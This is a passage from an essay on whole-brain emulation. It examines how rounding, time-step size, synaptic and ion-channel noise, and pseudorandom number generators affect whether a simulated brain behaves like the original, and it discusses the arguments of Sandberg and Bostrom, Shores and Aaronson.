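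To see whether such cases matter, they simulated one neuron with 1,000 plastic synapses, handling time at different levels of precision. This time even the average firing rate and the overall distribution of synaptic strengths depended on the precision. Some synapses grew stronger at one precision and weaker at another.

Learning therefore changes which errors matter in an emulation. A voltage error in a cell with fixed synapses fades within tens of milliseconds unless the rest of the network amplifies it, but an error in a synapse's strength persists and alters every later spike that passes through. In one synapse, this might matter no more than the chance effects of slightly different experiences. A shift in the whole distribution of strengths is more serious, because the emulated brain would then learn by a slightly different rule from the original, and the difference would grow with experience.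 The experiment used a single cell and a simple learning rule, so it doesn't show how large the shift would be in a brain, where other processes keep synaptic strengths within bounds.

### Floating point and fixed point

The effect of rounding depends on how a computer stores numbers. Floating point works like scientific notation in base two. A single-precision number uses 1 bit for its sign, 8 for an exponent that sets its scale, and 23 for its digits. Double precision uses 11 bits for the exponent and 52 for the digits. The gaps between neighbouring numbers therefore grow with the size of the numbers. In single precision, neighbouring voltages between −64 and −32 millivolts are about 0.000004 millivolts apart.

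Fixed point spaces its numbers evenly over a range that the programmer chooses in advance. With M bits there are 2^M levels. Engineers often give the ratio of the whole range to one level in decibels:

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ 20 log₁₀(2^M) dB

If 16 bits cover a range of 100 millivolts, enough for a neuron's voltage including its spikes, they give 65,536 levels about 1.5 microvolts apart. The ratio of the range to the gap between levels is then 96 decibels, and each extra bit adds about 6 decibels. London and colleagues calculated 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts of unexplained voltage variation in rat cortex, which is more than a thousand times that gap.

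That comparison is reassuring about any single rounding, but a simulation rounds at every update. The 16-bit floating-point format often called half precision has 11 significant bits. Because it uses some of its bits for the exponent, its gaps between −64 and −32 millivolts are about 0.03 millivolts, twenty times coarser than the fixed-point levels. If a program uses Euler's method for the neuron above, calculates each change accurately, and rounds only when it stores the new voltage, then with a step of 0.1 milliseconds the neuron first fires after about 32.4 milliseconds, which is nearly right. With a step of 0.05 milliseconds, which should be more accurate, it never fires. The voltage gets stuck at −51.25 millivolts, just below the threshold, because the change per step there is only half of one gap and the new voltage always rounds back to the old one.

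A programmer could avoid this by storing the distance from rest or by keeping a few more digits. Another remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the nearer number more likely, instead of always going to the nearest available number. If a change is three tenths of the gap between available numbers, the stored value moves by a whole gap three times in ten. The average is then correct, and the stuck neuron starts to climb again. Single results are no more accurate, but their errors are random instead of consistently in one direction.

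### Small errors that all point the same way

The same distinction applies to synaptic strengths. Some neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons in hardware, store each strength in fewer than ten bits. Suppose a cell's 10,000 excitatory synapses, each active once a second, together supply the 25 millivolts of input in the example. If 8 bits cover strengths from 0 to 1 millivolt, neighbouring levels are about 0.004 millivolts apart.

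If the program rounds each strength to the nearest level, some synapses become slightly too strong and others slightly too weak. Assuming steady input, the total is typically off by about 0.002 millivolts, and the firing rate changes by about 0.02%. If the program always rounds down, using the same hardware and number of bits, each strength loses half a level on average. The total falls by about 0.4 millivolts, and the neuron fires about 4% less often.

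The roadmap's looser test for a chaotic brain would miss this kind of error. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that if the errors in a model and its parameters are smaller than the brain's own noise, the result is practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done. An error of 0.4 millivolts would pass because it is well below the variation in rat cortex. Yet noise raises the voltage about as often as it lowers it, while this error consistently lowers it. If the same rounding affected every excitatory synapse in an emulation but none of the inhibitory ones, it would shift the balance between excitation and inhibition across the whole brain. To catch such errors, the test would have to compare averages as well as the size of the error.

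### A chaotic system that computers get wrong

The strongest warning about rounding comes from mathematics and involves no neurons. Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, studied a rule that is simple enough to solve exactly, the generalised Bernoulli map. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a constant β, and keeps only the part after the decimal point:

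x(next) = βx mod 1

Scientists who simulate chaotic systems have long accepted that the simulated path becomes wrong after a while, but have hoped that its long-run averages are right. They can test whether the averages are right with the Bernoulli map.

With β = 2, the simulation fails completely. In binary, multiplying by 2 moves every digit one place to the left, and the rule then drops the digit to the left of the point. Typical starting values have infinitely many digits, so the true path wanders over the whole range from 0 to 1 forever, and its average is one half. A single-precision number stores only 23 digits after its leading one, and each update uses one up, so the simulated path soon reaches zero and stays there. Double precision only delays this. The true system also contains a cycle between 1/3 and 2/3, but the computer can't follow it, because neither number has a finite binary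 form.

When β is not a whole number, the answers look plausible but are wrong. Boghosian and colleagues traced each of the roughly one billion single-precision numbers between 0 and 1 to the repeating cycle it ends in. This gave the result of an ideal simulation with infinitely many runs of infinite length, so the errors were not due to chance. For β = 3/2 there were only ten cycles, the longest with 11,050 steps. They compared the average values of x and its powers, up to the hundredth, with the exact answers. The errors reached 2.5% for β = 5/4, 7.5% for β = 3/2 and 14% for β = 4/3.

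Boghosian and colleagues conclude that extra precision can't fix the problem, and they expect something similar in simulations of turbulence and molecular motion. For β = 2, the claim about precision follows directly from the argument about digits. For fractional values, it is an inference from the single-precision cycles, and there is some reason to doubt it. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) points out that every computed path must eventually repeat, because a computer has only finitely many numbers. But it also reports that for the Gauss map, a chaotic rule that replaces x with the fractional part of 1/x, the longest cycle grows roughly as the square root of how many numbers are available. This can't be true at β = 2, where every path ends at zero, but it might be at fractional β. A billion numbers would then give a cycle of about 30,000 steps, in the same range as the 11,050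 that Boghosian and colleagues found for β = 3/2, and double precision would give about two billion. Longer cycles can cover the range more evenly, though they don't guarantee correct averages.

Stochastic rounding doesn't fix the worst case either. *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision* (2026) tested four maps with between 1 and 24 significant bits. For β = 2, every starting value had reached a single state after 149 updates, at every precision and under both ways of rounding, because a binary computer doubles a number exactly and has nothing to round. For the other maps, stochastic rounding at low precision also tended to leave the path stuck at one or two fixed values. Random rounding can't move a path off a value that the rule maps exactly to itself.

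Stochastic rounding helped a great deal in a different chaotic system. *Climate Modelling in Low-Precision* (2021) used the Lorenz equations, three linked equations often used as a standard example of chaos. With ordinary rounding, 32-bit arithmetic reproduced the long-run statistics of the 64-bit version well. The standard 16-bit format fell into a short repeating cycle, and an alternative 16-bit format with fewer digits collapsed to a single point. With stochastic rounding, the standard 16-bit format also matched the 64-bit version closely. The alternative format improved, but its statistics were still visibly off.

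### Do neural models share the fault?

The Bernoulli map fails at β = 2 because each update uses up one stored binary digit and supplies no new ones. In a leaky neuron, by contrast, each update adds a new rounding error in the last digit. At a step of 0.1 milliseconds, the leak in the example multiplies the voltage's distance from its ceiling by 0.995, which binary numbers can't represent exactly. If two copies of the cell receive the same input and neither spikes, a small difference between their voltages shrinks. Chaos comes from the connections between cells, which bring each neuron new input many times a second. Such a network therefore seems unlikely to run out of digits.

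Short cycles also look unlikely in a large network. The Bernoulli map has one variable, so a single-precision program has about a billion states to visit. A network of 1,000 neurons with 16-bit voltages has 2^16,000 possible states. If the square-root rule held, a cycle could be about 2^8,000 steps long, and no simulation would ever complete it. The rule comes from a system with one variable, so it may not apply to a network. A network that settles into a regular rhythm would repeat much sooner, but because of the model rather than the rounding.

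Spiking neurons do resemble the map in one way, because both contain a sudden cut. The neuron resets, and the map discards the whole number. Such cuts can make the long-run distribution of states jagged and hard for a computer to cover correctly. A modest bias like the one at fractional β, where averages look reasonable but are a few percent off, is therefore hard to rule out by argument alone. Random transmitter release in the model would probably help by repeatedly pushing the network out of any cycle, so a noise-free emulation has less protection against this bias.

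### What the largest simulations can afford

Brette and colleagues divide the computation needed to simulate one second of network activity into updating the neurons and delivering the spikes. A shorter time step requires more updates but doesn't change the number of deliveries. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, one spike per second and a 0.1-millisecond step, a network modelled on cortex needs as many updates as deliveries. Each update usually takes more work than a delivery, so halving the step nearly doubles the total computation.

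Updates outnumber deliveries by even more in a fly model. With 0.1-millisecond steps, the 140,000 neurons of Eon's virtual fly would need 1.4 billion updates per simulated second, compared with 50 million deliveries if each neuron fired once a second. Such a model is still small enough for modellers to use short steps. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can now simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system.

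At the scale of a mammal's brain, they say, the main hardware limits are memory and the speed of communication between processors, and no longer raw computing power, which favours storing numbers in fewer bits. A human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so storing one 32-bit strength for each takes about 400 terabytes, and 16-bit strengths take half of that. Simulations on large clusters of graphics processors have approached the size of the human brain, but with simplified neurons. Morrison and colleagues noticed that shorter time steps also need more memory, to hold spikes that are still on their way. Someone planning a human emulation would thus be tempted to use longer steps and fewer digits.

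The usual checks on large models would not isolate errors caused by time steps and rounding. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the field lacks standard criteria for evaluation. The first shared benchmarks test how well a model predicts future neural activity from past recordings and a wiring diagram. A poor prediction could result from the time step, a missing hormone or wrong synaptic strengths. Even a good prediction may depend on synaptic strengths that the modeller adjusted in ways that compensate for a coarse step, and those strengths would be wrong at any other step size.

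### Halving the step and doubling the bits

Modellers can check an emulation for numerical error without any data from a brain, which is not true of most of its other possible faults. They run the same model again with a shorter time step and more digits, then compare the results. Individual spikes in a chaotic network will differ anyway, so the comparison has to use statistics such as each cell type's mean firing rate, the irregularity of its spikes and the degree of synchrony. If the synapses can learn, the distribution of their strengths after a long run is also worth comparing.

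A single halving can mislead, as the neuron in the example shows when Euler's method simulates it:

| Time step | Firing rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 33.3 per second | +7.3% |
| 2.5 ms | 30.8 per second | −1.0% |
| 1.25 ms | 32.0 per second | +3.0% |
| 0.625 ms | 31.4 per second | +1.0% |

The second halving of the time step makes the result worse, because a spike's position within the step changes abruptly from one step size to the next. In a network with fluctuating input, averaging over many cells would reduce some of this unevenness, but several successive halvings are still needed to see whether a statistic is converging.

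A simulation that uses more steps should also use more digits. In the half-precision example, halving the step without adding digits stopped the neuron from firing, and a modeller could have wrongly concluded that the longer step was at fault.

A change in a statistic also has to be compared with chance variation, since two runs of a noisy or chaotic model will differ a little even at the same settings. The climate study measured this variation with five long high-precision runs from different starting points. It counted rounding error as small if the low-precision runs differed from the high-precision ones by no more than that. The same procedure would suit a neural network, provided the runs are long enough to distinguish a bias of a percent or two from chance variation.

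A model that passes could still be wrong if every version of it shares the same error. If Boghosian and colleagues are right that extra digits can't correct the errors in some chaotic systems, single and double precision could both give wrong averages, and close agreement between them would prove little. A modeller would be more likely to notice such an error by changing the kind of arithmetic as well as the number of digits, for example by repeating the run with stochastic rounding or with spike times that aren't restricted to the grid. It would also help to test the same program on a small network whose average rates mathematicians can calculate exactly.

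## What does the brain's noise do, and can pseudorandom numbers replace it?

Shorter time steps and more digits don't replace missing noise, so a modeller has to add randomness in the right amounts and places. Whether pseudorandom numbers are good enough depends on what noise does in a living brain and on whether any of its effects depend on the source of the randomness.

### Where the noise comes from

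Much of the brain's noise comes from synapses. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* (Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham, 2020) reports that at most synapses about half of arriving spikes release no transmitter. The probability of release ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 across synapses in the central nervous system, and measurements in living animals suggest values near the low end. When a synapse releases a packet of transmitter, the effect on the next cell also varies, because packets differ in content and the receptors respond partly at random.

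Sedigh-Sarvestani, Palmer and Contreras (2019), in *Thalamocortical synapses in the cat visual system in vivo are weak and unreliable*, measured this in living cats. They recorded at the same time from cells in the visual part of the thalamus and in the visual cortex, and found 36 connected pairs. On average, 37% of the thalamic cell's spikes caused no detectable change in the cortical cell's voltage (range across pairs 7% to 56%). The detectable responses averaged 0.89 millivolts, but in one pair they ranged from 0.18 to 6.1 millivolts. Some of the missing responses may have been small responses hidden by an inhibitory signal arriving at the same moment, rather than failed releases.

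Synapses also release transmitter when no spike has arrived. This is rare at any one synapse, but a cortical neuron has thousands of them. If each of 10,000 synapses did this once every 100 seconds, the neuron would receive 100 such signals a second. Izhikevich and Edelman's model at first needed this random release to stay active.

Ion channels, which open and close at random, are the other main source. If a patch of membrane has N channels, each open with probability p, the fraction open at any moment varies with a standard deviation of

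√(p(1 − p)/N)

If p is one half, that is 5 percentage points for 100 channels and 0.05 points for a million, so channel noise matters most in small structures. Suppose one open channel carries 2 picoamperes and the cell's resistance is 100 megaohms. The channel then shifts the voltage by up to 0.2 millivolts, a hundredth of the distance from rest to threshold in the earlier example. Thin fibres have far higher resistance. Faisal, White and Laughlin (2005), in *Ion-Channel Noise Places Limits on the Miniaturization of the Brain's Wiring*, calculated that in axons less than about 0.1 micrometres across, the opening of a single sodium channel can set off a spike.

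Randomness also occurs at the molecular level. Sandberg and Bostrom note that some gene-regulating proteins and some molecules inside synapses are so few that individual collisions can decide whether a gene switches on. A model of spikes and ion channels could represent such events only as random changes in its parameters.

### Weak signals and thresholds

A modeller who removes the noise would normally keep the average, so a synapse that delivers 1 millivolt half the time becomes one that delivers 0.5 millivolts every time. This would change little if neurons simply added up their inputs. But neurons fire only when their input reaches a threshold, so an input that stays just below it triggers no spikes.

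Rusakov and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified neuron that fires whenever its input exceeds a threshold θ. The input varies around a mean μ, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the probability of firing is

q = Φ((μ − θ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. With the threshold set at 1, the formula gives:

| Noise (σ) | Chance of firing, mean input 0.8 | Chance of firing, mean input 1.2 |
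|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 66% |

Noise helps the neuron respond to weak input and makes it less reliable with strong input. A moderate amount of noise also makes a weak signal easier to detect than either no noise or a lot of it, an effect called stochastic resonance. Suppose that a faint stimulus raises the mean input from 0.6 to 0.8. Without noise, the neuron stays silent either way and transmits nothing about the stimulus. With σ at 0.3, the stimulus raises the chance of firing from 9% to 25%. With σ at 2, the chance rises only from 42% to 46%, so the stimulus is again hard to detect. Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments that found stochastic resonance in touch receptors and other sensory systems.

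Rusakov and colleagues point out that lowering the threshold would also let the neuron detect the weak signal, and more reliably than noise does. If every neuron could keep its threshold at the best level, zero noise would always be best for transmitting information. They doubt that neurons can do this, because learning keeps changing the strengths of synapses and the excitability of cells. Noise also turns the all-or-nothing jump in the table into a gradual rise, which moving the threshold can't do. The gradual rise lets the neuron respond differently to a wider range of inputs.

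An emulation without noise would therefore miss some faint signals that the original brain could detect. Its designers might recover some of the lost sensitivity by adjusting the cells' thresholds, but that would alter properties that were supposed to be correct.

### Firing rates when synapses are unreliable

The cat researchers tested what happens when synapses lose their variability but keep the same average effect. They modeled one cortical cell as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron and drove it with spikes recorded from up to 50 thalamic cells while cats watched a flickering random pattern. In one version, the synapses failed as often and varied in strength as much as the measurements showed. In the other, every spike produced a response of constant size. The average conductance, which is how much the synapses opened the cell's membrane to current, was the same in both versions.

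With 50 inputs, the cell with unreliable synapses fired 7.8 spikes a second, and the cell with reliable ones fired 1.8. The average voltage was the same in both and stayed below threshold, so only fluctuations could make the cell fire. The fluctuations differed in size by only about 1 millivolt, but the researchers found that firing rises roughly exponentially with fluctuation size, so this small difference had a large effect.

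Variation in the size of synaptic responses raised the firing rate more than synaptic failures did. When synapses could fail but every successful response had the same size, the firing rate rose less than when the sizes also varied. Unreliable synapses still raised the firing rate when spikes that arrived together were more likely to fail together.

This is one model cell without feedback from other cortical cells, so the fourfold difference may not carry over to a whole cortex. But it does show that deleting noise can cause a consistent error. Every cell just below threshold would fire too little, so a whole brain built this way would be less active than the original. Such an error can change a network's regime. A network might compensate by adjusting its synapses, as Izhikevich and Edelman's model did, but an emulation that did this would no longer have the synaptic strengths that the scan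 recorded.

### Irregular firing at high rates

Cortical neurons respond differently each time they receive the same stimulus. A common measure of this variability is the Fano factor, the variance of the spike count divided by its mean. For a Poisson process, in which spikes occur at random and independently, the Fano factor is 1 at any firing rate. In the cortex it stays roughly constant from a few spikes a second to hundreds, so neuroscientists call cortical firing Poisson-like.

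Chaos alone can produce irregular firing at low rates, as it did in the earlier simulations when their noise was turned off. In *Poisson-Like Spiking in Circuits with Probabilistic Synapses*, Moreno-Bote (2014) simulated networks with balanced excitation and inhibition and raised their firing rates by increasing their input. Without synaptic noise, the Fano factor fell to very low values above about 50 spikes a second, whether the connections were sparse, dense or complete. At such rates, the average input is enough to push the neurons over threshold, so they fire at nearly regular intervals. When synapses released transmitter at random instead, the Fano factor stayed roughly constant over a hundredfold range of rates, even with no noise in the external input and no fine-tuning of the network.

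A short calculation shows why failures work so well. Suppose that a presynaptic cell's spike count has a Fano factor F, and each spike gets through with probability p, independently of the others. The number that get through has a Fano factor of

1 − p + pF

If a cell fires exactly 100 spikes every time, the Fano factor of its spike count (the variance divided by the mean) is 0. If each spike has a 0.5 probability of getting through a synapse, the number that get through varies around 50, with a Fano factor of 0.5. At a probability of 0.2, the Fano factor is 0.8. Every synapse therefore makes a regular spike train irregular again, and the variation grows with the firing rate. If the model replaces the failures with half-size signals that always arrive, the 100 regular spikes produce 100 identical responses and the variation is gone.

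Moreno-Bote tried other kinds of noise, randomly varying either transmission delays or the exact moment of each spike, but in both cases firing became regular at high rates. A deterministic version of synaptic depression, in which a synapse weakens after repeated use, also failed to keep firing irregular. For the network to behave like cortex, the noise has to be at the synapses, and its variance has to grow with the input.

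Nobody has shown that a person would lose consciousness if their fast-firing neurons became too regular. But Moreno-Bote's result means that a noise-free emulation could look right at rest and still fire too regularly when a strong stimulus or effort drives its neurons hard. Tests of resting activity alone would miss this error.

### Switching between rival images

When each eye sees a different picture, such as a house and a face, people usually don't see a blend. They see the house for a few seconds, then the face, then the house again, switching at irregular intervals. The pictures never change, so the switches must come from inside the brain.

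One explanation for the switch from the house to the face is that the cells representing the house tire and those representing the face take over. *Noise-Induced Alternations in an Attractor Network Model of Perceptual Bistability* (Moreno-Bote, Rinzel and Rubin, 2007) proposes that noise causes the switch. In its model, two groups of neurons inhibit each other, and the network has two stable states, one for each percept. Random fluctuations occasionally push the network from one state into the other, and without them it stays in the same state.

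If they are right, a noise-free emulation could see the house for as long as it kept looking. If fatigue drives the switches and noise only makes them irregular, the emulation would alternate at regular intervals. Both mechanisms probably contribute, because a purely fatigue-driven system would switch more regularly than people do, and a purely noise-driven one would need fluctuations of just the right size. Of the effects discussed so far, this one concerns experience most directly, because it involves what a person consciously sees from moment to moment. But an emulation stuck on the house would still be seeing a house, so losing noise here would alter the content of consciousness without removing consciousness itself.

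### Random-looking numbers from a formula

All of these effects depend on the statistics of the noise, and a program can reproduce statistics without any real randomness. A pseudorandom generator applies a fixed rule over and over, beginning with the seed. A classic rule multiplies the current number, adds a constant, and keeps the remainder after division. A toy version is

x(next) = (5x + 3) mod 16

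Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, and then 7 again. To simulate a synapse that releases transmitter half the time, the program could draw a number for each spike and release transmitter if the number is below 8.

The toy generator has a period of 16, so it repeats after 16 draws. Every generator's sequence must eventually repeat, like any path that a computer calculates. Nolte and colleagues gave two runs of their simulated rat cortex identical noise by reusing a seed.

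A pseudorandom sequence can have a long period and still be a poor substitute for noise. The toy sequence visits every number from 0 to 15 once per cycle, so its average is right, but odd and even numbers alternate. If the program released transmitter whenever the number was odd, the synapse would release on every second spike, giving a release probability of exactly one half but no noise.

### Enough numbers for a lifetime

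To be generous, suppose that a human brain has 10¹⁵ synapses and that each needs ten random draws a second, which leaves room for failed release, spontaneous release and variable responses. A life of 80 years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so the emulation needs

10¹⁵ × 10 × 2.5 × 10⁹ = 2.5 × 10²⁵ draws

or about 2⁸⁴. The Mersenne Twister, which Makoto Matsumoto and Takuji Nishimura published in 1998 and which many programming languages adopted as their standard generator, has a period of 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1. That number has about 6,000 digits. The emulated life would use up a negligible part of it.

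Some pseudorandom number generators would repeat too soon. The emulation makes 10¹⁶ draws a second, so a single generator with a period of 2⁶⁴ would start repeating after about half an hour. One with a period of 2¹²⁸ would not repeat for about 10¹⁵ years.

In practice, the program would run many generators in parallel, perhaps one for each synapse, and might not have enough distinct seeds for them. Many programs accept only 32-bit seeds, which allow about 4.3 billion values. With 10¹⁵ synapses, more than 200,000 would share each seed. Synapses with the same seed would use the same series of random numbers, so those with the same release probability would succeed and fail on the same draws. A neuron can average out the failures of its many synapses because those failures are independent. Shared seeds would remove that independence across the whole brain without changing the failure rate of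 any single synapse. Longer seeds avoid the problem, as do generators that calculate each draw from the synapse's own number and a counter.

A brain lives through only one history, so an emulation needs only one that is typical of what real noise would produce. It doesn't need the ability to produce all the others, and a seeded generator can't produce most of them. If each draw were a single coin flip, the 2.5 × 10²⁵ draws could in principle come out in 2 to the power of 2.5 × 10²⁵ different ways, while the Mersenne Twister has fewer than 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ distinct starting points.

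### When a respected generator gave wrong physics

Whether a generator's output is typical enough is an empirical question, and physicists have wrongly assumed that it was. Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong simulated the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours, in *Monte Carlo simulations: Hidden errors from "good" random number generators* (1992). The exact energy of the two-dimensional version is known, so they could check their results against it.

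They used an efficient method that Ulli Wolff had introduced a few years before. The program picks a magnet at random and grows a cluster from it, drawing a random number to decide whether to add each aligned neighbour. It then flips the whole cluster. Their random numbers came from several generators, including R250, which physicists regarded highly. R250 makes each number by combining the two that came 103 and 250 places earlier in the sequence. With R250, the energy was wrong by far more than chance allowed, and an older, simpler type of generator did better. Numbers at fixed distances in R250's sequence are related, and Wolff's method was sensitive to those relations because of how it used up numbers while growing clusters.

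The same could happen in a simulated brain if a synapse's pseudorandom draws became correlated with a rhythm in the network. The resulting error would be the kind of bias described in the previous section. R250 had passed the usual tests, so passing a general test doesn't guarantee that a generator is safe for a particular simulation.

Tests have become much harder since then. Pierre L'Ecuyer and Richard Simard published TestU01, a widely used collection of tests, in 2007. Its toughest set, BigCrush, applies 106 statistical tests to hundreds of billions of numbers. The Mersenne Twister fails a few of them because each bit it produces is a simple combination of earlier bits, but several newer generators pass them all.

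Cryptographic generators offer a stronger guarantee, because they are designed so that nobody without the key can feasibly tell their output from true randomness. If an emulation's firing rates or synchrony differed measurably between such a generator and true random numbers, running the emulation would distinguish the two and so break the generator. The security of these generators is a well-tested conjecture, and the argument assumes a sufficiently long key. But it covers every statistic that anyone could feasibly measure, including those nobody has thought to test. A modeller could also switch to a different type of generator and see whether any results change, which would have revealed the problem with R250.

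### The roadmap's answer

Sandberg and Bostrom consider the objection that computers are deterministic while brains contain true randomness. They answer that a simulation can include enough noise. The exact strength and frequencies of that noise may matter, but they see no reason why stochastic resonance would fail with pseudorandom noise, provided that the sequence takes long enough to repeat. If pseudorandom numbers were not good enough, a physical device could generate truly random ones from quantum events. In their table of possible complications, they rate the need for true randomness as "very unlikely".

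They make one exception, for "hidden variables" in the brain's noise. Variation that looks random might carry information, in which case a generator with the right statistics would still leave something out. They say there is no evidence that such variables exist or are necessary.

Synapses do have hidden variables in an ordinary sense, though. In the cat recordings, 20 of the 36 connections changed strength depending on how recently the last spike had arrived. In 17 of these, responses to a spike that followed another within 50 milliseconds were on average 32% smaller than responses after a longer gap. In most of the 20, the gap also affected how likely a spike was to produce no detectable response. A modeller who used the same failure probability for every spike would get the overall failure rate right but miss this dependence on history. The modeller can fix this by modelling the synapse's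 supply of transmitter and letting it set the probability for each spike. Better random numbers or a quantum device would not help, because the model is missing a mechanism.

The same reasoning applies to any hidden variable scientists could find. Once they know what it depends on, they can put it in the model, and the remaining randomness is whatever no known variable predicts. The receiving neuron either gets transmitter or doesn't, and the signal doesn't show whether a formula or an atom determined this. Someone could still hold that consciousness needs truly random events, even if those events change no spikes or statistics. Better simulated noise couldn't settle that claim, because it would be about what consciousness is made of.

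### Shores's case for analog and "wild" noise

In *Misbehaving Machines*, a philosophical reply to the roadmap, Shores (2011) is more doubtful about simulated noise. Shores accepts that a mind could run on materials other than nerve tissue, but asks whether a digital machine could reproduce the brain's noise well enough.

The roadmap argues that noise blurs an analog system's continuous values, so a digital approximation only has to be as fine as the blur. Shores turns this into an "argument for noise". Neurons learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections, and noise lets them try settings they would not otherwise reach. Citing A. F. Murray's work on learning in neural-network circuits, Shores writes that analog noise is much better at this than digital inaccuracy, because it varies continuously and so offers endless alternatives. Digitally simulated noise might therefore be inadequate.

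This argument has a gap. An imprecise digital circuit may well learn badly, because rounding can hold a value at the same wrong number every time, but a programmer adds simulated noise separately, on top of precise arithmetic. A standard generator can return about 9 × 10¹⁵ different values between 0 and 1, so noise spread over a range of 1 millivolt would come in steps of about 10⁻¹⁶ millivolts. The continuum would matter only if learning depended on differences smaller than that, but ion channels and synapses disturb the voltage by a tenth of a millivolt or more.

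Learning may not need finely graded noise. Neftci, Pedroni and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines*, built networks whose only added noise came from synapses that randomly passed on or blocked each signal. This randomness let the networks explore different patterns of activity, the role Shores assigns to analog noise, and kept them from relying too much on particular connections. The spiking version learned to recognise handwritten digits with an error rate of 4.4%, better than earlier spiking networks that learned without labelled examples. The networks performed equally well with neurons updated in discrete steps. Results from a small machine-learning task can't show that a human brain would learn normally with simulated noise, but they count against the claim that noise has to be continuous to help learning.

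Shores also suggests that the brain's type of randomness may be hard to simulate. Some researchers describe the brain's fluctuations as 1/f noise, or pink noise, in which the power at each frequency is inversely proportional to the frequency. Slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones, and a disturbance can have effects long afterwards. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot classed 1/f noise with "wild" randomness, which also includes extreme events that a bell curve would make almost impossible.

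A computer can easily produce 1/f noise. The physicist Richard Voss devised a method in the 1970s that works with dice. A program using it rolls the first die every millisecond, the second every 2 milliseconds, the third every 4, and so on, doubling the interval each time, and adds up the current numbers. The first few dice produce the fast changes and the last few produce the slow ones, so the total is close to 1/f noise. Forty-two dice would cover a lifetime, since the last would change only about every 70 years. The program needs fewer than two rolls per millisecond on average, because it rolls the later dice so rarely, and all the rolls can be pseudorandom.

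The total of 42 dice also follows a bell curve closely, so 1/f noise need not contain extreme events. A separate formula can produce them. If u is a random number between 0 and 1, then u^(−2/3) has infinite variance in theory. Half of its values are below 1.6, but one in 10,000 is above 464. A real neuron's voltage can't have infinite variance, because it stays within a range of roughly 100 millivolts. If the brain's slow fluctuations arise from the interaction of its neurons, an accurate emulation should produce them without a special generator.

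Shores also worries about identity. If a person's brain and its emulation are both subject to wild noise, they could "veer off wildly" from each other, and the emulation might turn out to be a different person. Shores compares this to copying a slot machine. A copy that paid out on the same pulls as the original would be accurate but no longer unpredictable, so an unpredictable copy would have to pay out on different pulls. Divergence doesn't require wild noise, though, since ordinary transmission failures were enough to make two runs of the rat model diverge. If divergence makes an emulation a different person, then the original would also have become a different person if its synapses had failed at different times.

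### Aaronson and quantum states that nobody can copy

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson, a computer scientist, takes the idea of hidden variables more seriously than the roadmap does. His subject is free will, and he begins by agreeing that pseudorandom numbers can replace ordinary randomness. He imagines a robot that makes decisions using the decay of radioactive atoms. He doubts that anyone would seriously say the robot had lost its free will if engineers replaced the atoms with a pseudorandom simulation and changed nothing else.

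He thinks a different kind of uncertainty, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, might matter. It applies when there is no agreed way to assign a probability, as with whether humans will contact aliens within 500 years. By contrast, nearly everyone would say a stock index has a one-half chance of ending in an even digit three weeks from now. A pseudorandom generator can imitate any known probability distribution, but it can't imitate an event that has no distribution to copy.

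Aaronson looks for a physical source of such uncertainty in the no-cloning theorem, which says that no physical process can make a perfect copy of an arbitrary unknown quantum state. He imagines that some quantum states, which he calls "freebits", go back to the beginning of the universe without ever passing through a large object that someone could have measured instead. Photons from a laser in the next room would not be freebits, because a scientist could measure the laser and predict the photons' statistics. If freebits exist and reach the brain, chaos might amplify them until they change a decision. A single photon might nudge a few molecules near a sodium channel, causing the channel to open and a neuron to fire. No outside observer could then predict the decision, or even its probability.

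Aaronson's proposal needs several things to be true at once. He suggests the faint radiation left over from the early universe as a possible carrier of freebits, but raises two objections. The radiation set out about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so someone would have to explain how a freebit survived until then. Also, a person in a deep mine, shielded from the radiation, would presumably lose this freedom until coming back up. A photon from this radiation must also affect the brain without leaving any other large trace that a scientist could measure. Neuroscientists whom Aaronson quotes don't know how much of the randomness of ion channels comes from quantum effects and how much from the ordinary jostling of molecules.

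Amplification is the more plausible part of the freebit proposal. Aaronson asks how long a microscopic change takes to affect the whole brain. Simulations suggest that a single extra spike does so in well under a second, although nobody has measured the step from a photon to a spike. But chaos would amplify the brain's ordinary noise just as readily, so fast amplification alone is not evidence for freebits. A synapse whose failure rate drifted in ways that no measurable cause could explain would be better evidence, but it would still be hard to interpret, because a cause that scientists hadn't found yet would look the same.

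If Aaronson's picture were correct, the roadmap's backup plan of drawing random numbers from a quantum device would not fully solve the problem. Quantum measurement outcomes have known probabilities, while Aaronson's point depends on states whose probabilities nobody can know. An engineer might feed the emulation photons from the early universe, which would make its future as unpredictable as a brain's. But a digital emulation would still store its current state in ordinary bits, which anyone with access can copy perfectly.

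Aaronson thinks emulations have a different moral status because they can be copied. He opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, except possibly by their owner. Deleting one of several copies of an emulated brain would then be at worst like damaging property, since the owner could restore it from a backup, but he says deleting the last copy should count as murder. He sees it as an advantage that this rule does not depend on whether emulations are conscious. His proposal therefore gives no reason to think that an emulation with pseudorandom noise would lack experiences. He claims only that the freebit picture is coherent and that evidence could refute it, and says he remains sceptical of it.

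## Must an emulation follow the same path as the brain, or only stay in the same range?

Even an emulation with correct wiring and realistic noise would soon do something different from the brain it copies. Some scientists who doubt that computers can be conscious count this divergence as evidence for their view. The usual reply is that a brain restarted from the same state would also diverge from its first run. This is a reason not to require an exact path, but it doesn't show that the emulation would stay in the right range.

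### The objection from chaos

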